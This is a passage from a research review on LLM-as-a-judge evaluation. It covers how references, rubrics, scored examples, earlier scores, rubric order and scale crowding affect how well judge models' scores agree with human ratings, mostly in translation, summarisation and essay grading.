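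[(65.2 − 68.8) + (68.0 − 68.8)] / 2 = −2.2

This compares the reference with the source, not with having neither. DeepSeek-R1 might still have done much worse with no source and no reference.

Two 2026 studies tested judges with and without a reference and got different results. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Gemini 3 Flash rated translations into five languages, including French, Khmer and Javanese. Adding a reference changed its correlation with human ratings by less than 0.07, raising it in some cases and lowering it in others. That change is small compared with the correlations themselves, which were 0.73 or higher, although a consistent gain of that size would be useful.

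*Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) did find a consistent gain from references, on texts full of culture-specific items. Adding a reference raised the Kendall correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings on all five qualities tested, including from 0.41 to 0.46 for fidelity and from 0.45 to 0.47 for naturalness. The paper attributes the gain to the reference showing an accepted translation of a term the judge may not know. This suggests that references remain useful where a judge lacks knowledge, even if it reads both languages well.

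The results of WMT's 2025 competition also suggest that references help, though less directly. Lavie and colleagues report that language model judges were best at ranking systems, but three simple metrics that compare a translation with a reference took the top places for single translations. Professional translators had written the references from scratch. The metrics differ from the judges in many ways besides using a reference, so the result does not show that a reference would have improved the judges. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and say it needs more analysis.

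All of this evidence comes from translation. Huang and colleagues suggest that their findings may extend to other kinds of generated text, but other tasks differ from translation in ways that could change the results. An article and its summary are usually in the same language, so a judge's weakness at comparing languages would not matter, but the article may be too long for the judge to check every detail. References should also work differently from task to task, since a maths problem often has one correct answer while a news article has many good summaries.

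### Changes in the score itself

A correlation shows whether a reference makes scores more accurate, but not how much it moves them. If a reference lowered every score by 15 points, the correlation with human ratings would stay the same, as it did for the generous judge, but fewer translations would reach a pass mark. Huang, Qian and Zhan mostly report how well scores agree with human ratings, so a user cannot tell from their results how much scores are likely to shift when a reference is added to the prompt.

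In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) measured the shift for trained metrics, not for prompted judges. Trained metrics are models trained on human ratings to output a score directly. For 6,902 good translations in 14 language directions, the researchers replaced either the source or the reference with one from an unrelated example and left the translation unchanged.

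| Metric | Correct inputs | Wrong source | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.446 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.846 | 0.438 | 0.236 |
| MetricX-24 (lower is better) | 3.2 | 12.5 | 15.6 |

A wrong reference lowered COMET's score about ten times as much as a wrong source. The gap was much smaller for the other two metrics. For translations out of English, a wrong reference and a wrong source affected MetricX's score about equally.

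Gain and colleagues argue that the source should have more influence than the reference, because faithfulness in translation means faithfulness to the source. Their example is "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", where "his" could mean either man. If the reference makes it Mohan's proposal, a translation that keeps the ambiguity is still correct and should not lose points.

The argument is sound, but the test does not fully match it. After each replacement, the metric has a source and a reference that contradict each other and no information about which is wrong, so a large drop is reasonable. COMET still gave 0.840 to translations of entirely different sentences, which is harder to defend. An unrelated reference is also a much cruder fault than those that occur in practice, where a reference usually has the right general meaning and a few mistakes.

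Huang and colleagues looked at such weak references with prompted judges. From the Chinese–English data, they selected 343 source sentences whose references had themselves lost at least 2 points for errors, together with 5,488 translations of them. GPT-3.5's Kendall correlations were:

| Shown with the translation | All Chinese–English items | Items with weak references |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.228 | 0.196 |
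| Source | 0.220 | 0.142 |
| Reference | 0.286 | 0.169 |
| Both | 0.274 | 0.187 |

The judge did best on these items when given neither a source nor a reference. The reference's Shapley value fell from 0.056 on the full set to 0.009 on these items, and for Llama 2 70B it fell from 0.056 to −0.009. Huang and colleagues conclude that poor references worsen the performance of judges that use them.

However, the correlation also fell sharply for the source-only prompt, which contains no reference, so some of the decline must come from the sentences themselves. Sentences that a professional translator gets wrong are probably harder to judge by any method. A cleaner test would score the same translations twice, once with a good reference and once with a flawed one, and record both the scores and their accuracy.

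The source text can also contain errors. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) studied exam-style questions machine-translated from English into nine languages. One English question had "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", and the German translation reproduced the mistake. A judge that marks this as a translation error penalises the translation for a mistake in the source.

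To see how often this happens, Thellmann and colleagues measured the share of marked errors that fell on passages where the English itself was odd. It was 6% for GPT-5.2, 8% for human annotators, 13% for Llama 4 and 14% for Mistral Large. GPT-5.2 also decided which English passages were odd, so its low share may only reflect consistency in attributing problems to the source.

### Guidelines in translation prompts

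The guidelines that Qian and colleagues tested were a short summary. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) compared prompts at three levels of detail, using a much stronger judge, GPT-5.2, at temperature zero. The judge marked errors in 600 English–Russian translations, two for each of 300 source texts. The brief prompt contained little more than the task and a severity scale. The full prompt added a definition of each error type, and the third version also gave examples of each.

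| Prompt | Error detection (F1) | Better translation identified |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | 34.2 | 59.7% |
| Full definitions | 31.2 | 58.3% |
| Full definitions with examples | 39.3 | 56.7% |
| Human expert | 45.5 | 75.3% |

F1 combines the share of real errors that the judge found with the share of its marked errors that were real. Popov and colleagues conclude that definitions alone constrain the judge too much, but that adding examples makes the definitions useful. The gain from examples is fairly convincing, but the 3-point loss from definitions is less convincing because three runs of a similar prompt in a related test varied by almost as much, from 37.5 to 40.3.

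The prompt that was best at finding errors had the lowest accuracy at picking the better translation, but the difference between 59.7% and 56.7% is only 9 of the 300 pairs and could easily be chance. Still, a prompt that improves the list of errors does not necessarily improve the ranking based on that list.

A judge may also ignore a clear guideline. Almaghout and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B an adapted version of the instructions for human annotators. One rule was to give zero to any translation in the wrong language or language variety. About 60% of the translations that should have been in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. Human annotators gave these zero and agreed very closely with each other (alpha above 0.90). The judges gave these translations high scores because the meaning was right, and their alpha with the human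 annotators was negative.

Almaghout and colleagues attribute this to the judges' difficulty in telling closely related varieties apart. Alternatively, the judges may have identified Modern Standard Arabic but not applied the rule. Prompting them to name the variety before scoring would distinguish between the two explanations and show whether a clearer instruction could help.

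## What guidelines, rubrics and other scores in the prompt change

A rubric might make scores more accurate by bringing the judge's criteria closer to those of human raters. It might also make scores more consistent by leaving less open to interpretation, but most experiments measure only accuracy.

### How much instruction does a judge need?

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) compared four levels of instruction in *Evaluating the Evaluator*. They used eight datasets of summaries, stories, dialogue, reasoning and other answers, which people had rated on a total of 34 qualities. At the lowest level, they gave no prompt and measured how predictable each text was to the model. At the other three, models rated the texts from 1 to 5. With a generic prompt, they rated only how good the response was. With a more specific one, they rated a named quality, such as logicality, without a definition.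 The full rubric defined the quality and described each score. For logicality, a 1 meant the story was "full of absurd things" and a 5 meant it fully agreed with common sense.

These are the average correlations with human ratings for the three prompts:

| Judge | Generic prompt | Quality named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
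| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Naming the quality raised the average of these six judges by 0.037, and the full rubric added another 0.017. GPT-4 Turbo gained almost nothing from the rubric, and Phi-3 did worse with it. Only the small Llama and Mistral models gained more than 0.05.

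The rubric helped more on some tasks than on others. Compared with naming the quality, it raised the correlation from 0.273 to 0.340 on one set of stories and from 0.349 to 0.392 on step-by-step reasoning. The gain was only 0.007 on news summaries, and there was none on dialogue. Murugadoss and colleagues suggest that models already recognize fluent or relevant text well but need more guidance on unusual qualities. Even so, the effect on single qualities was uneven. The rubric raised the correlation for harmlessness from 0.749 to 0.928 and lowered it for insightfulness from 0.444 to 0.339.

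Each score in this study was the average of 20 replies at temperature 0.3, so the results are informative about accuracy but don't show whether a rubric makes a single score more repeatable.

### The comparison with perplexity

The measure of predictability was perplexity, which is calculated from the probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens of a text:

perplexity = e^(−average log probability per token)

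If every token had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4. More predictable text has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity correlated with human ratings of how well a text reads at 0.51, compared with 0.44 for prompted scores. Perplexity did much worse on qualities that depend on the task. For how well a dialogue reply used the supplied facts, Llama 3 70B's perplexity correlated with human ratings at 0.084, compared with about 0.30 for its prompted scores.

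Perplexity probably looks better than it is because of one result, a correlation of exactly 1 with human ratings of harmlessness, which is implausible for more than a handful of items. Excluding harmlessness cuts perplexity's average lead over the generic prompt on the individually reported content qualities by more than half.

Still, the comparison raises the possibility that judges give higher scores to familiar-sounding text instead of following the instructions. Stureborg and colleagues found some evidence of this on SummEval. Summaries that GPT-4 gave a 2 for coherence had an average perplexity of 8.15, while those it gave a 5 averaged 5.34. For summaries that experts gave a 2 or a 5, the averages were 6.80 and 6.36. Some relationship is expected because well-written text tends to be predictable, but GPT-4's scores followed predictability much more closely than the experts' did.

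### Does clearer wording make scores steadier?

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, measured steadiness and accuracy in the same experiment. They split rubrics into small criteria, had five judges apply them, and found which criteria the judges disagreed on most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote only those criteria, without seeing any human ratings.

On SummEval, the rewriting raised alpha among the five judges from 0.577 to 0.646. Their agreement with the experts barely changed (a Kendall correlation of 0.501 before and 0.494 after). Rewriting an equal number of randomly chosen other criteria left alpha at 0.572, so the gain depended on the choice of criteria. On medical conversations and dialogue replies, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

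Han and Kim measured repeatability separately from agreement between different judges, by running each judge three times. The table shows how often two runs gave the same summary different scores.

| Judge | Original rubric | Rewritten rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.6% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.6% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10.2% | 5.1% |

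Three judges became more consistent and two less consistent, and the average barely changed (10.4% and 9.7%). Clearer wording therefore made the judges agree more with each other, but it did not reliably make each judge more consistent or bring its scores closer to the experts'. Han and Kim point out that an editor without human ratings can't determine how the human raters interpreted an ambiguous criterion. It may choose a different interpretation, which all the judges then share. The editor was also from the same model family as three of the judges, which may have made its wording easier for them to agree on.

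Some criteria are confusing for reasons other than vagueness. One of the medical criteria is met only if the reply does not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 generated a correct explanation that a reply should fail because it asked follow-up questions, then marked the criterion as met.

### Reordering and relabelling the rubric

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* kept the content of the rubrics and changed their layout. Five judges rated answers from 1 to 5 at temperature zero. The standard prompt described the scores in order from 1 to 5. Other versions went from 5 to 1, used a random order, or replaced the numbers with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals (i to v). These are the Spearman correlations with human ratings, averaged over two datasets with a total of 4,781 answers:

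| Judge | Standard | 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.561 | 0.580 | 0.578 | 0.560 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.537 | 0.546 | 0.532 | 0.537 | 0.520 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.524 | 0.527 | 0.507 | 0.535 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.506 | 0.506 | 0.482 | 0.486 | 0.470 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.500 | 0.515 | 0.490 | 0.500 | 0.503 |

The largest change was a drop of 0.036, for Qwen3 8B with Roman numerals. A random order hurt every judge except GPT-4o. Larger shifts occurred on a set of only 320 answers that used GPT-4.1's scores as the standard instead of human ratings. On that set, a random order lowered Qwen3 8B's correlation from 0.66 to 0.51.

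The paper recommends unconventional but orderly layouts, such as listing the scores from 5 to 1 or using letters. Reversing the order is reasonable, since it did no harm on average and helped GPT-4o and Mistral a little. The case for letters is weak, because they helped DeepSeek-V3 by 0.011, hurt Qwen3 8B by 0.020 and made almost no difference to the other models.

Layout had little effect on how often most judges used each score, but Qwen3 8B was again an exception. The scores of individual answers may still have changed.

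Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, identified one reason why order matters. Choosing from a list of described scores is like answering a multiple-choice question, and models often favour options in certain positions. The researchers rotated the list so that every score appeared equally often in every position. A judge with no such preference would pick each position 20% of the time. The preferred position differed between models, so no single order is neutral for all judges. On SummEval, Gemma 3 27B picked the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B picked the last 16.8% of the time and the first 27.8%. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference.

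### Attaching a score to the reference

In the scoring-bias study, judges also saw a reference answer labelled with a score from 1 to 5. Adding this reference had a much larger effect than changing the layout. When the label was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 judges tended to give the answers they were rating scores similar to the label. Agreement with human ratings generally rose with the reference's score. For the Qwen3 judges, only references scored 4 or 5 led to better agreement than no reference.

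References scored 5 did not raise scores in the same way. DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the answers a 5 when it had no reference, and gave fewer 5s when it had a top answer for comparison. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* therefore recommends using only full-mark references.

This is sensible advice, but the experiment can't separate the effect of a reference answer's score from the effect of its text. The dataset included only top-scoring reference answers, so GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote weaker ones to match the lower scores. A judge that sees a poor answer labelled 2 may be copying the number, or it may be comparing the answer it grades with a poor one. Attaching different scores to the same reference answer would separate the two effects.

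### Rating several qualities in one reply

To save time and money, people often ask a judge to rate several qualities at once. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 rate summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order, in a single reply. A summary can be well organised but get the facts wrong, so a coherent summary isn't necessarily consistent. The correlation between the two scores was 0.315 in the experts' ratings and 0.979 in GPT-4's.

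The square of the correlation between two sets of scores is the share of variance they have in common. For coherence and consistency, this share is about 10% in the experts' scores and 96% in GPT-4's, so once GPT-4 had rated coherence, its consistency score added almost no information.

The likely cause is that each new score depends on the scores already in the reply, just as it depends on any reasoning written before it. Starting with a 4 for coherence, for example, can make a 4 for consistency more likely. Psychologists call the influence of an earlier number on a later estimate anchoring.

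A high correlation between scores could come from anchoring, but it could also arise because the judge forms one general impression of a text and bases every score on it, which is known as a halo effect in human raters. Changing the order of the qualities tests for anchoring more directly. GPT-3.5's coherence scores had a Kendall correlation with the experts' scores of 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 when second, 0.359 when third and 0.368 when last. The drop is modest, but a general impression of the text would not explain why position matters.

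Newer models are also sensitive to order. Xu and colleagues had six judges rate several qualities of stories and summaries from 1 to 5 in one reply, and varied the order in which the qualities were listed. A quality's average score typically differed by 0.2 to 0.5 points between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions in the list, and by 0.80 points for one quality that Qwen3.5 9B rated.

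Anchoring can also make scores much less accurate. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, used yes-or-no questions to check whether responses followed instructions. GPT-4o's Kendall correlation with human ratings was 0.464 when it answered each question in a separate request, but 0.167 when it answered all of them in one reply, where it also said "yes" far too often. Llama 3.1 70B's correlation dropped by about as much, from 0.445 to 0.166. The differences were much smaller on school essays, where separate requests were better for 12 of 13 qualities with Llama but only 8 of 13 with GPT-4o.

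A correlation of 0.979 is not typical of all judges. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared judges with trained human raters on two sets of essays. It used a Rasch model to account for each essay's overall quality and each rater's severity, then measured the halo effect as how strongly the scores for different qualities still moved together. On one set, the median was 0.19 for the judges and 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other, it was 0.37 for the judges and 0.53 and 0.59 for the human raters. No judge showed a stronger halo effect than the human rater with the higher median.

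Stureborg and colleagues recommend rating one quality per reply. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this by default, citing halo effects in people and related effects in LLM judges. Using separate requests keeps earlier scores out of the context, so they can't influence later ones, but a judge may still form the same general impression each time.

### Showing the judge an earlier score

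Some systems have a model revise a text until a judge passes it, and keep the previous score in the judge's prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of that score in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, using eight judges and 20 fixed texts on a 0–5 scale. They told the judge that the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score, which was actually random and always below the pass mark of 4.

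Average scores fell by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. The drop was statistically clear for seven of the eight judges. For Claude, the share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points.

The value of the previous score did not always matter. On one piece of creative writing, adding a previous score to the prompt cut the probability that GPT-4.1's score began with a 5 from 93% to almost zero, whether the previous score was 1.0 or 3.9. On one summary, however, each extra point in the previous score raised the new one by about 0.27. The scores may have changed partly because the prompt indicated that an earlier attempt had failed. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the previous score because the prompt also gained an attempt count.

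For that summary, telling the model to ignore the earlier score stopped that score's value from affecting the new one but did not prevent the overall drop (0.46 points with the instruction and 0.43 without). Leaving the earlier score out of the prompt is safer.

### Scored examples

Scores can also be put in a prompt deliberately, as examples that show a judge what a high or low score looks like. Huynh and colleagues gave GPT-4o a rubric and asked it to rate each essay quality in a separate request. Adding three scored essays and some background to the rubric raised its agreement with human ratings for all 13 qualities, by 0.052 on average. For word choice in one set of essays, the Kendall correlation rose from 0.452 to 0.554. It was 0.439 when the judge rated every quality in one reply.

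Llama 3.1 70B did not benefit, as its correlation rose for five qualities, fell for seven and stayed the same for one. On the instruction-following task, adding examples to the yes-or-no questions hardly helped GPT-4o (0.464 to 0.471) and slightly hurt Llama. Huynh and colleagues suggest that these examples were less relevant because they came with different questions from those the judge had to answer. The essay examples answered the same assignment as the essays being rated.

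Examples can also reduce a judge's preference for certain positions in the rubric. Xu and colleagues found that two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect.

Who scored the example also matters. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) proposes giving the judge an example it has already scored once, as a fixed point of comparison. This could make scores steadier across items, but if the judge scores too generously, the example's score will be too high as well. Only an example with a human score gives the judge information about how humans use the scale.

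### Asking for reasoning first

Asking models to reason has not reliably fixed any of these problems. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a step-by-step check weakened position preferences by only 8%. When Kapetanovic and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to analyse each criterion separately, the drop caused by an earlier score grew from 0.43 to 0.63 points. That result comes from a single summary, so it may not generalize.

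The evidence on accuracy is also mixed. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort 441 business messages into three compliance categories. When the prompt contained no earlier label, asking for reasoning raised the share of correct answers from 48.8% to 52.4%, but the instruction to ignore earlier scores raised it almost as much, to 51.9%. Much of the gain from asking for reasoning may therefore have come from adding a firmly worded instruction, not from the reasoning.

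In Han and Kim's test on medical conversations, scores agreed less with physicians when the prompt asked for an explanation first than when it used the plain rubric (0.619 against 0.681, where 1 is perfect agreement). The two prompts also differed in other ways, so asking for an explanation may not have caused the difference.

### The case for detailed rubrics

The best argument for a detailed rubric is that without one, a model has to grade by its own standard of quality. That standard may be adequate for fluency, but a school that wants to reward the use of evidence, or a company with unusual safety rules, needs to put those criteria in the prompt. Human raters also receive guidelines, and it seems unreasonable to expect a model to match their ratings without the same information.

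Examples and background improved GPT-4o's grading on every essay quality. In Murugadoss and colleagues' study, the full rubric helped most with unusual qualities. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) presents RULERS, a method that turns a rubric into a fixed procedure and links each score to evidence in the text. RULERS agreed with human scores better than other methods in most tests on four benchmarks, and its scores changed less when the rubric's wording or order changed.

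*ResearchRubrics* (2025) shows that model judges can apply very detailed criteria. It has 2,593 of them for grading AI research reports. When judges could only mark each criterion as met or not met, they matched human verdicts with an F1 of 0.72 to 0.76. Allowing partial credit lowered F1 by about 0.20. Some of that drop is expected, because random guessing would score about 0.50 with two equally common verdicts and 0.33 with three.

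These results don't show that more detail is generally better. RULERS also requires evidence and adjusts scores to the human scale, so its success can't be credited to the rubric alone. *ResearchRubrics* shows that detailed criteria are workable, but its agreement figures don't include a shorter prompt for comparison. Murugadoss and colleagues compared detailed prompts with shorter ones and found small average gains from the added detail, though with models from 2024. Han and Kim's results suggest that wording still matters little when current models grade familiar qualities. Completely rewriting the original rubrics changed agreement with people by less than 0.01 on all three datasets.

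A rubric should therefore help most when the desired standard differs from the model's own, if the model follows the rubric. The judges that gave high scores to translations in the wrong variety of Arabic had an explicit rule and did not apply it. Testing a rubric on items that people have already rated would reveal such failures, but checking whether judges agree with each other might not.

Detailed rubrics can also be useful for knowing what each score means, even if they don't make the scores more accurate. The developers of the Salamandra language models described every score for this reason, though they accept in the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) that less detailed rubrics may agree better with human ratings. They also found that some qualities were hard to divide into five distinct levels, even for experts, so they used a yes-or-no scale for those.

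## Scores that crowd near the top of the scale

Even with a rubric that describes every score, a judge may give only the top few. Girrbach and colleagues found this when they had twelve judges rate pairs of chatbot answers. On a 1–10 scale, preferred answers often averaged above 8, but judges such as Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B also gave the rejected answers averages of 7 to 8.

Such a narrow range produces many ties. The study reports strict agreement, which requires a higher score for the preferred answer, and lenient agreement, which also accepts a tie. On a 1–5 scale, Llama 70B's strict agreement was 50.1% and its lenient agreement was 92.6%, so it gave tied scores in 42.5% of pairs. The table gives both figures for three of the judges.

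| Judge | Scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Rejected answer higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The finer scale reduced ties for all three models, but only Llama gained much. InternLM's ties fell by 35.2 points, of which 17.4 became correct orderings and 17.8 became wrong ones, about the same split as random guessing would produce.

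GPT-4 supplied the preferences, so these figures measure agreement with another model rather than with people. Some ties may be fair, since a person might see no difference between the two answers. High averages do not prove poor calibration either. In two other sets of chatbot answers that Girrbach and colleagues used, human ratings averaged 3.49 and 3.81 out of 5 (6.6 and 7.3 on a 1–10 scale). Showing that a judge is too generous requires human ratings of the same texts.

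### How crowding magnifies noise

On a 1–10 scale, a one-point change between runs is a ninth of the full range. If nearly all items get scores between 7 and 9, the same change covers half the range in use.

Suppose two essays deserve a 4 and an 8, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. A judge that uses the whole scale puts the essays in the wrong order about 0.2% of the time. If another judge squeezes the whole scale evenly into the range from 7 to 9, the essays' average scores are about 7.7 and 8.6, and the judge gets the order wrong 26% of the time. The squeezing would not matter if the errors shrank by the same factor, but rounding to whole numbers can be enough to keep them from shrinking that much.

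### Crowding in more recent tests

A finer scale does not necessarily prevent ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100 at temperature zero. It used only about 20 distinct scores and gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of same-prompt pairs. The reference labels that came with the data tied in 16.1% of pairs. All the answers came from Llama models, and two of the four for each prompt came from the same model with the same instructions, so many pairs were probably close in quality.

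Crowding can also hide differences between whole systems. In *Preserving What Matters*, Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026) had a judge rate, on a scale of 1 to 10, five models' summaries of scientific papers, government reports and patents. Every model's average score for avoiding invented facts was at least 9.97 on every dataset. If the judge used whole numbers, at most 3% of any model's summaries scored below 10.

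Those scores may be right, because good models might rarely invent facts in a summary. But they are little help in judging what a summary leaves out. On a set of contracts, eight models' scores for avoiding invented facts all rounded to 1.00 out of 1, while their summaries kept between 14% and 46% of the important details about people, companies and other entities. The judge's completeness scores partly reflected these omissions. GPT-4o's summaries kept the fewest details and got the lowest score (0.71, against 0.89 for the best model).

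The scores crowded near the top even though the judge could give low ones. When models had to summarise several documents in 100 words, their average scores for avoiding invented details fell to between 3.6 and 7.0. Fahimi and colleagues think the judge mistook omitted details for invented ones, which would make these scores too harsh.

### Steady scores that are wrong

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured the repeatability of judge models' scores separately from their agreement with people's scores. After some training to follow instructions, GPT-2, a very small and old model, wrote 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100, and two judge models small enough to run on a local computer scored it three times with a rubric.

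| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with human average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average difference from human score | +23.0 | +9.5 |
| Average size of error | 27.7 | 18.6 |

Llama scored more consistently than Qwen, but less accurately and more generously. Noise cannot explain its low correlation with the human scores. Llama's scores hardly varied between runs, and the human raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.967 on average, so the correlation could have been close to 1 despite the noise. About 92% of Llama's total error came from scores that were too high, compared with about 76% of Qwen's (calculated from the last two rows).

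The correlations varied widely between types of question, which the overall figures did not show. On factual questions, they were 0.592 for Llama and 0.678 for Qwen. On maths, they were 0.026 for Llama and 0.506 for Qwen. Llama also made its largest errors on maths, averaging 36 points. On reasoning and writing, the correlations for both models were 0.16 or below. Each type had only 60 answers, so small differences between these figures mean little.

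The two judges' scores correlated more with each other (0.531) than either judge's did with people's scores. Checking one judge against the other would therefore overstate how well each agrees with people.

A judge may not overrate better answers by as much. GPT-2 probably wrote many poor answers, and a judge scoring an answer worth 10 out of 100 has far more room to err upwards than downwards.

### Are current judges still generous?

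Early judges mostly leaned towards approval. *Judging the Judges* (2024) treats a judge as giving the right verdict some of the time and guessing otherwise, then estimates how often a guessing judge marks an answer "correct". The estimate was 69% for GPT-4 and 99% for Llama 2 70B, but only 19% for JudgeLM 7B, a model trained for judging.

Measurements from 2026 are more mixed, and some judges are too harsh. In the Brazilian essay audit, *LLM Judges as Raters*, 11 of the 12 judges scored below the human average. Claude Opus 4.6 was 147 points too low out of 1000 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 189 too low, while Llama 3.3 70B was 30 too high. Changing the temperature from 0.7 to zero moved a judge's average by at most 9 points, so random sampling does not explain the harshness. On four sets of English school essays, all 11 judges marked lower than two trained raters, by an average of 12% to 31%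 of the scale. The two raters differed by only about 1%.

Girrbach and colleagues also tested Qwen3 32B, one of the harsh essay judges, on chatbot answers, where scores were high overall. A judge's leniency on one task is therefore hard to predict from its leniency on another. Models may be comparing teenagers' essays with more polished writing, but the audit did not test this.

In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026), expert native speakers graded answers about Egyptian and Iraqi language and culture. Four of the five leading models used as judges gave scores that were 2.0% to 6.6% higher than the experts' on average, and the fifth, GPT-5.4, gave scores that were 1.1% lower. Only one expert graded each answer, so the smaller gaps could reflect how strict individual experts were.

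The closest match with human scores comes from a simpler task, rating how positive or how toxic single sentences are. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave this task to ten models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. On a 1–7 scale, the models' average scores typically differed from the human averages by 0.07 points for positivity and 0.16 for toxicity. The sentences were chosen to cover a wide range, so crowding would have been easy to see. The models could use the whole scale when describing a sentence, but judging the quality of an answer is a different task.

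The same study also had the judges mark 600 answers to very difficult exam questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answer in the prompt. The judges were right 96.5% of the time. With a short prompt, 81.3% of their mistakes were wrong answers marked correct. A long prompt with detailed instructions and examples cut this to 52.4% but barely changed accuracy. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the share was at least 96.6% under every prompt. Another Gemini model had written the answers, so Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that Gemini 3.7 Flash may favour text from its own model family.

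Stronger models may be stricter judges. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 models scored each other's answers, and the models whose answers got higher scores tended to give lower scores (a correlation of −0.685). This is weak evidence because the study covered only 12 models, and it does not show that the stricter judges were more accurate.

### Errors that depend on the text

Subtracting a constant cannot fully correct a judge whose error depends on the text.

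GPT-4's preference for predictable wording is one source of such errors. Stureborg and colleagues found that this preference was stronger than the experts' for all four qualities of a summary. The table shows how much lower the average perplexity was for summaries scored 5 than for those scored 2. A larger number means a stronger link between high scores and predictable text.

| Quality rated | GPT-4 | Experts |
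|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 2.81 | 0.44 |
| Relevance | 2.02 | 0.88 |
| Consistency | 1.55 | 0.99 |
| Fluency | 1.44 | 1.32 |

GPT-4 was close to the experts on fluency but much further from them on coherence and relevance, which should depend less on individual words.

GPT-4 tended to give higher scores to summaries of news articles with more predictable wording, even though the summariser had not written the articles. For coherence, the average perplexity of the articles was 8.32 when GPT-4 gave the summary a 2 and 6.51 when it gave a 5. When experts gave those scores, the averages were almost equal (7.67 and 7.63). If predictable articles were easier to summarise well, the experts' scores should show the same pattern as GPT-4's. These are correlations, and a stronger test would be to reword the same summary and have GPT-4 score it again.

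This preference could favour text written by language models, which tends to be predictable to other models. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research that links judges' preference for their own output to how familiar the text is, as well as to which model family wrote it.

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models rate search results from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The models scored 45% to 67% of passages above the human label and only 5% to 12% below it. They often gave irrelevant passages a 1 or 2, but seldom a 3. The models also rated passages that Gemini 2.5 Flash had rewritten and checked to make sure they kept their meaning. Switching between active and passive voice made little difference, but shortening a passage consistently lowered its score.

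Lengthening tended to raise low scores and sometimes lowered high ones. Any change to the passages would produce part of this pattern, because a score at either end of the 0-to-3 scale can only move toward the other end. The shortened versions may also have lost useful details that Gemini's check missed.

The quality of an essay can affect the judge's error. In the Brazilian essay audit, judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human score on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Some of this gap arises because the highest human scores are partly high by chance. *LLM Judges as Raters* avoids this problem on the English essays by grouping them by one rater's scores and comparing the judges with the other rater. Judges still understated the differences between essays on two of the four sets, but they showed no such effect on another and exaggerated the differences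 on the last.

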